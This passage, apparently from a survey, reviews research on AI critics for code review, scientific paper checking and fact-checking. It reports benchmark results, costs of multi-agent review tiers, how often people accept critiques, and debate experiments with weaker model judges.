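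Missing context probably contributed too. Four of the five models found none of the performance bugs, such as querying a database far more often than necessary. Kumar and colleagues explain that recognizing these bugs requires knowing how much data the program handles and how its parts fit together, which a diff does not show.

The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower than Haiku across all 150 changes (0.343 vs. 0.365). Sonnet had higher precision (55.8% vs. 48.6%) but lower recall (24.8% vs. 29.3%). Under the rule of Trębacz and colleagues, Sonnet could still be the better reviewer for a team that most needs to avoid false alarms. The study was part of a project at VibeOps, which sells a code-review system, and all the models used that system's prompt.

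MCR-Bench tests whether a model can follow a code change through several rounds of review. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Static to Dynamic*, assembled 2,269 real cases with an average of 3.8 rounds each. In each round, a model had to identify defects and say whether they were new, still open, resolved or reopened. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 score for identifying defects, 0.551, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.542. The models could read the earlier discussion, which had already named some of the defects, so these scores should not be compared directly with scores from other benchmarks.

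In MCR-Bench, 32.5% of false alarms came from reporting a defect that the author had already fixed, the most common cause. Another 27.8% came from presenting a suggestion or speculative concern as a defect, and 22.4% from not knowing the project's conventions. Among the missed defects, 25.1% were ones the model had stopped tracking between rounds. Another 23.4% depended on connections to other files or effects elsewhere in the program, which repository access could help a critic find.

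Specialized review software did not solve these problems. Zheng and colleagues ran six models inside two existing review systems, and 11 of the 12 combinations had a lower F1 score than the same model prompted directly. The systems were designed for a single round, so they may do better in that setting.

MCR-Bench also rewards some comments that the Codex reviewer should avoid. About 47% of the defects in the benchmark are trivial or minor, and only about 35% concern how the program behaves. The rest concern things such as naming, code comments, layout and organization. A reviewer that reports only serious bugs would therefore have low recall on this benchmark, even if developers preferred it.

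Most of these tests also use human review comments as the answer key, so a model gets no credit for finding a real bug that people overlooked. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 99 papers from 2015 to 2025 and recommends adding tests that build and run the code. A failing test could confirm a model's complaint even if no human reviewer had made it. Other benchmarks give models more of the context that a human reviewer would have. For example, *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) supplies the full project for 1,000 manually checked pull requests.

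### Several reviewers on one change

Commercial systems now combine repository access with parallel critiques. Anthropic released a research preview of its Code Review system in March 2026. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check the findings to remove false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. Larger changes get more agents. A review takes about 20 minutes and usually costs $15 to $25. A person still has to approve the change.

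Anthropic uses the system on nearly all its own pull requests. The share that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This suggests high precision, but engineers may ignore doubtful findings without marking them. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many bugs the system misses.

The system finds issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. It finds issues in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5. It therefore finds at most 7.5 issues per 1,000 changed lines in large pull requests, compared with more than 10 in small ones. The system may miss more in large pull requests despite the extra agents, or large pull requests may include more routine code.

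GitHub's reviewer, Copilot code review, has three multi-agent tiers, including an eight-reviewer tier called Max that Pogorelec reported in December 2026:

| Tier | Reviewers | How it filters findings | Estimated share of issues caught | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Four | Vote | 57% | About 4 minutes | $0.19 |
| Balanced | Three | Check by another model | 61% | About 4 minutes | $1.18 |
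| Max | Eight, using three models | Check by another model | 67% | 12 minutes | $7.90 |

Lite publishes a finding only when enough reviewers report it, so it can discard a real bug that only one of them noticed. Balanced and Max check the findings with an additional model, which can open files outside the change. This check resembles OSVerify's validator and allows a finding from a single reviewer to be published. Balanced had the highest share of comments about real issues, 75%. Max left about two findings per review, compared with just over one for each of the other tiers.

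Extra recall costs more per issue with Max, the highest tier. If 100 changes each contained one issue, Balanced would catch four more than Lite for an extra $99, or about $25 each. Max would catch six more than Balanced for another $672, or $112 each. If a developer's time costs a dollar a minute, Max is worth the extra money only when a missed issue would take up nearly two hours of that time. These estimates treat the median costs as averages. GitHub also tested the tiers on different work. It used 1.4 million pull requests, including external ones, for Lite and Balanced, and 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft for Max. It intends Lite for checks during development and Max for a final review before developers merge a change.

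Using several reviewers can cost less than using one. When GitHub replaced Lite's single agent with a group in September 2026, the cost per review fell by about 8%. According to GitHub, the average number of comments that developers addressed rose by 47% for high-severity findings, 31% for medium and 11% for low. However, the number of addressed comments can rise even if false alarms also increase.

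GitHub also tested whether different models find different bugs, using *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), a benchmark of 219 changes to open-source projects. With the same budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, 4.9 percentage points more than the best set-up with one model (61.3%).

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* reached the opposite conclusion about combining models. Adding another model's findings to those of Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered the F1 score from 0.365 to between 0.304 and 0.333. Kumar and colleagues report that recall also fell, from 29.3% to 22.6% or less. Keeping every finding from both models cannot lower recall, so the published figures must involve some other difference in the calculation and are weak evidence against using more than one model.

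GitHub has also addressed the most common false alarm in MCR-Bench, a complaint about something the author has already fixed. Its reviewer now closes its own comments when a later change resolves them. On repeat reviews, it hides findings unrelated to the latest changes, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). This reduces distraction but could hide a real bug that the first review missed.

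Using a fixed number of reviewers wastes compute on simple changes. In a November 17 update, also titled *Copilot code review* (2026), GitHub added an adaptive setting that sets the depth of review for each pull request and gives routine changes a quick pass. GitHub is also developing a way to assign different models to different parts of a change, depending on how complex the code is.

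## What people gain from critiques of papers and factual answers

Developers can often check a critic's comment by running the program, but readers of a research paper or a factual answer usually have no such test, so the value of a critique depends more on what the reader does with it. For a critique to help, the critic has to find the error, the reader has to accept the finding, and the reader's final judgement has to be better than it would have been unaided. Most studies measure only one or two of these outcomes.

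### Finding real errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark that tests whether critics can find 91 errors in 83 papers from 2024 or later. The papers' authors had acknowledged the errors, which range from faulty proofs to duplicated images, and 32 of them led to retractions.

OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its complaints matched a known error. The 6.1% precision figure counts every other complaint as false. Experts checked this assumption on two withdrawn papers and found only one real error among the unmatched complaints, a wrong unit. In the mathematics paper, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro criticized only the one section that the actual gap did not affect.

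Newer models do better, at least on proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on the 29 SPOT errors that involve proofs or equations in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which runs the same model with much more compute, found 26 (89.7%).

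Comparing these figures with o3's 21.1% exaggerates the progress. The 21.1% figure includes duplicated images, none of which o3 found in four attempts. With the same number of attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the proof and equation errors at least once. The newer test also used more lenient grading, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. It measured only recall, so it doesn't show whether PAT's criticisms are more precise than o3's.

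*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision of a GPT-5 checker that lists the mistakes in published AI papers and then checks its own list for false alarms. In 60 papers, it reported 316 mistakes, and the researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. They considered only 86 of the 263 potentially substantive. The rest were slips such as wrong cross-references, which SPOT would count as false alarms unless the paper's author had acknowledged them. Part of the gap between 6.1% and 83.2% therefore comes from different definitions of an error. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted into their own papers.

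Critics still raise false alarms often enough to change which one looks best. In *SciReview*, a benchmark of research texts in which experts inserted errors, GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average. When a single false alarm disqualified a review, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%.

### Finding inserted errors

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared complete review systems as well as models. They inserted errors into 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and pure mathematics, in five steps:

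1. A program finds passages that could hold an error, such as equations, proofs, claims and descriptions of experiments.
2. A model rewrites some of these passages and explains why each new version is wrong.
3. A program discards changes that overlap or break the formatting.
4. A second model discards changes that look like typing errors or do not make the passage wrong.
5. A program puts the remaining changes into the paper.

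The researchers checked 40 of the insertions by hand. They judged 33 to be valid errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. A critic got credit for an error only if it quoted the altered passage and a model judge agreed that its explanation matched.

OpenAIReview, an open-source system, reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims, which helps it notice when a later passage contradicts an earlier one. The table compares its recall with that of a single prompt on a 24-paper subset:

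| Model | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

With GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview raised recall from 67.0% to 85.2% for flaws in experiments, but only from 45.8% to 47.3% for small changes to formulas, which a reader can detect without the rest of the paper. All the models ran without their reasoning modes, so the gains come from the extra passes over the paper. Together, the six models found 83.3% of the errors.

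Two other systems did worse. Reviewer3, a commercial product, found 26.5%, and coarse, an open-source system, found at most 20.7%. Both limit their output to roughly five to ten important comments per paper, while OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 19 in a related test. Comparing the systems by recall alone therefore favours OpenAIReview.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure precision, because only an expert could tell whether a comment on an unaltered passage identified a real error in the original paper or a hallucinated one. The recall figures may overstate how well the models find the errors that matter most to experts, since models chose and wrote the inserted errors and may have chosen ones that other models easily detect.

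### Whether authors accept the comments

Nguyen and colleagues also put OpenAIReview online, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and studied 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users voted on only 690 of the 27,587 comments (2.5%), 407 in favour and 283 against. The 59% approval rate is not an estimate of precision, because users chose which comments to vote on and may have misjudged some.

A model sorted the 283 rejected comments by the likely reason for the vote, and the researchers checked a sample:

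| Likely reason | Comments |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 109 |
| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 |
| Nitpick | 49 |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 |
| Misread file | 18 |
| Unclear | 1 |

In the 63 dismissed cases, the critic had apparently found a real problem but the reader was not convinced by its comment, though the researchers considered some of these problems minor. Users could also mark comments as resolved, and did so for 41% of those they voted against, compared with 24% of those they voted for. Many probably did this to dismiss the comment, so a resolved mark is no better a sign of acceptance than a developer's edit after a code review.

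Google tested the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) with authors preparing to submit papers to STOC 2026, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. Woodruff writes in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that participation was optional and only the authors saw the feedback. The tool used an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them before it answers. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) write in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that combining these lines of reasoning reduces hallucinations.

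Jayaram and colleagues decided against running a model many times and giving authors all the results, because this would produce too many complaints for each serious error found. If each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, ten runs produce about 100 complaints and, on average, one critical error. Independent runs may also examine the same pages closely. A later version of PAT, which Google built for the machine learning conference ICML, therefore divides a paper by theme and gives more compute to the harder parts. A final model merges the reports and uses web search to check for invented papers and theorems.

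Among 124 STOC authors who answered a survey, 92.7% called the feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% said it was mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Many authors evidently found it worthwhile to sort true criticisms from false ones. They were experts on their own proofs, and a reader with less knowledge might not be able to do this. For 11.6%, or about 14 authors, PAT found a gap in the theory that took more than an hour to fix. One wrote that the team had missed a simple bug for months and that it made the proof entirely wrong.

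The survey shows that some authors accepted important findings. It does not measure how many errors PAT missed or how many false criticisms authors accepted. Without a comparison group, it also cannot show how many gaps the authors would have found themselves. Satisfied authors may also have been more likely to respond. Even the basic figures can be uncertain. For the ICML trial, Jayaram and colleagues report that 90.7% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 73.3%.

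A randomized trial at another machine learning conference, ICLR 2025, provides firmer evidence that people act on critiques. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 criticized reviews that people had written. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative, although a clearer review can still reach the wrong conclusion about a paper.

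### Which help makes fact-checkers more accurate

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure whether people's final judgements improve. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had the right answers for 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. They built a fact-checking model that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a judgement. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took a majority vote, and used the share of runs that agreed as the model's confidence.

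The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the model could help people with these difficult sentences, even though it was worse at them. They divided raters among ten conditions, one without help and nine that showed different parts of the model's work. These were the main results, compared with raters who had no help:

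| What raters saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Overall judgement | More accurate | No significant effect |
| Overall judgement and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and judgements | More accurate | Less accurate |
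| Two opposing arguments | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Raters who saw the quotations, reasoning and judgements reached 86% accuracy when the model was right, the best result in that column. But they over-relied on the model, accepting its wrong conclusions in cases they would have judged better alone, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Showing them the model's confidence did not prevent this. The people working with CriticGPT had likewise let some of its false complaints through.

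Only the selected quotations, shown with the search results, significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. When the model was right, raters who saw the quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the model was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help. This smaller difference could be chance, but the quotations may have been useful even then.

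In a larger follow-up, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when people with this evidence judged the difficult sentences. However, the 89.3% came from an earlier round, and some of the raters had gained practice since then. In a later round, unassisted raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round (both figures are for individual raters, without voting). Quotations no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them the model's full reasoning, judgements and confidence reduced it. A team that uses a critic to assist people therefore has to keep testing whether it helps.

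These results apply to sentences the model was unsure about. Its judgements might mislead people less often on easier sentences, where it is usually right.

### Model judges in place of people

Experiments with people are slow, so some researchers use a weaker model in place of a human reader. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model answers a problem, a critic based on the same model agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges the answer after both have argued. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge sees only the argument of the model that wrote the answer. The problems were programming tasks and the visual rule-finding puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

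The critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases and objected to a right one in 0.8% to 10.7%. Most of the answers were right, so these shares hide how often the critics missed an error. The table converts them to false acceptance and false rejection rates. The last column gives the change in the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong answers, when the critic joins:

| Critic and judge | Task | Critic's false acceptance rate | Critic's false rejection rate | Change in judge's F1 |
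|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 22% | 1% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 27% | 5% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 53% | 4% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 37% | 16% | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Opus 4.6 endorsed half of the wrong puzzle answers but still helped its judge, because it was better than Opus 4.5 at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better at this than the judge.

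The judges that benefited from a critic also checked its objections. They did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts that the researchers examined with a critic present. For gpt-oss-20B, that share fell from 82% without a critic to 31% with one, as the model began to summarize the arguments instead of testing them. A Claude model classified this behaviour and no human checked its classifications, so the large drop is more reliable than the exact percentages.

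Critics fabricated objections less often on the puzzles than on code. This may be because the worked examples make a false rule easy to refute, while a false account of what a program does can convince a judge that cannot run it. On most papers and factual questions, a reader of the critique is in a position closer to that of the judge assessing code.

Judges that benefited from the critic did just as well when they read only its first statement, which takes less compute than a full debate. The human raters at Google DeepMind gained nothing from opposing arguments, but in that experiment one model had to argue both sides, whereas these critics could agree with a right answer. Neither experiment tested whether people would benefit from a critic that chooses its own side.
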